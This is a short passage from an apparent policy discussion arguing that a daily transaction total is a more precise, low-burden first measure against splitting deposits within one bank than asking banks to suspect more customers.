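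These drawbacks depend on how precise the rule is. A daily total avoids much of the vagueness and discretion, and adds little work if the bank already has the names and amounts. It would be a better first step against splitting within one bank than telling banks to be suspicious of more customers.
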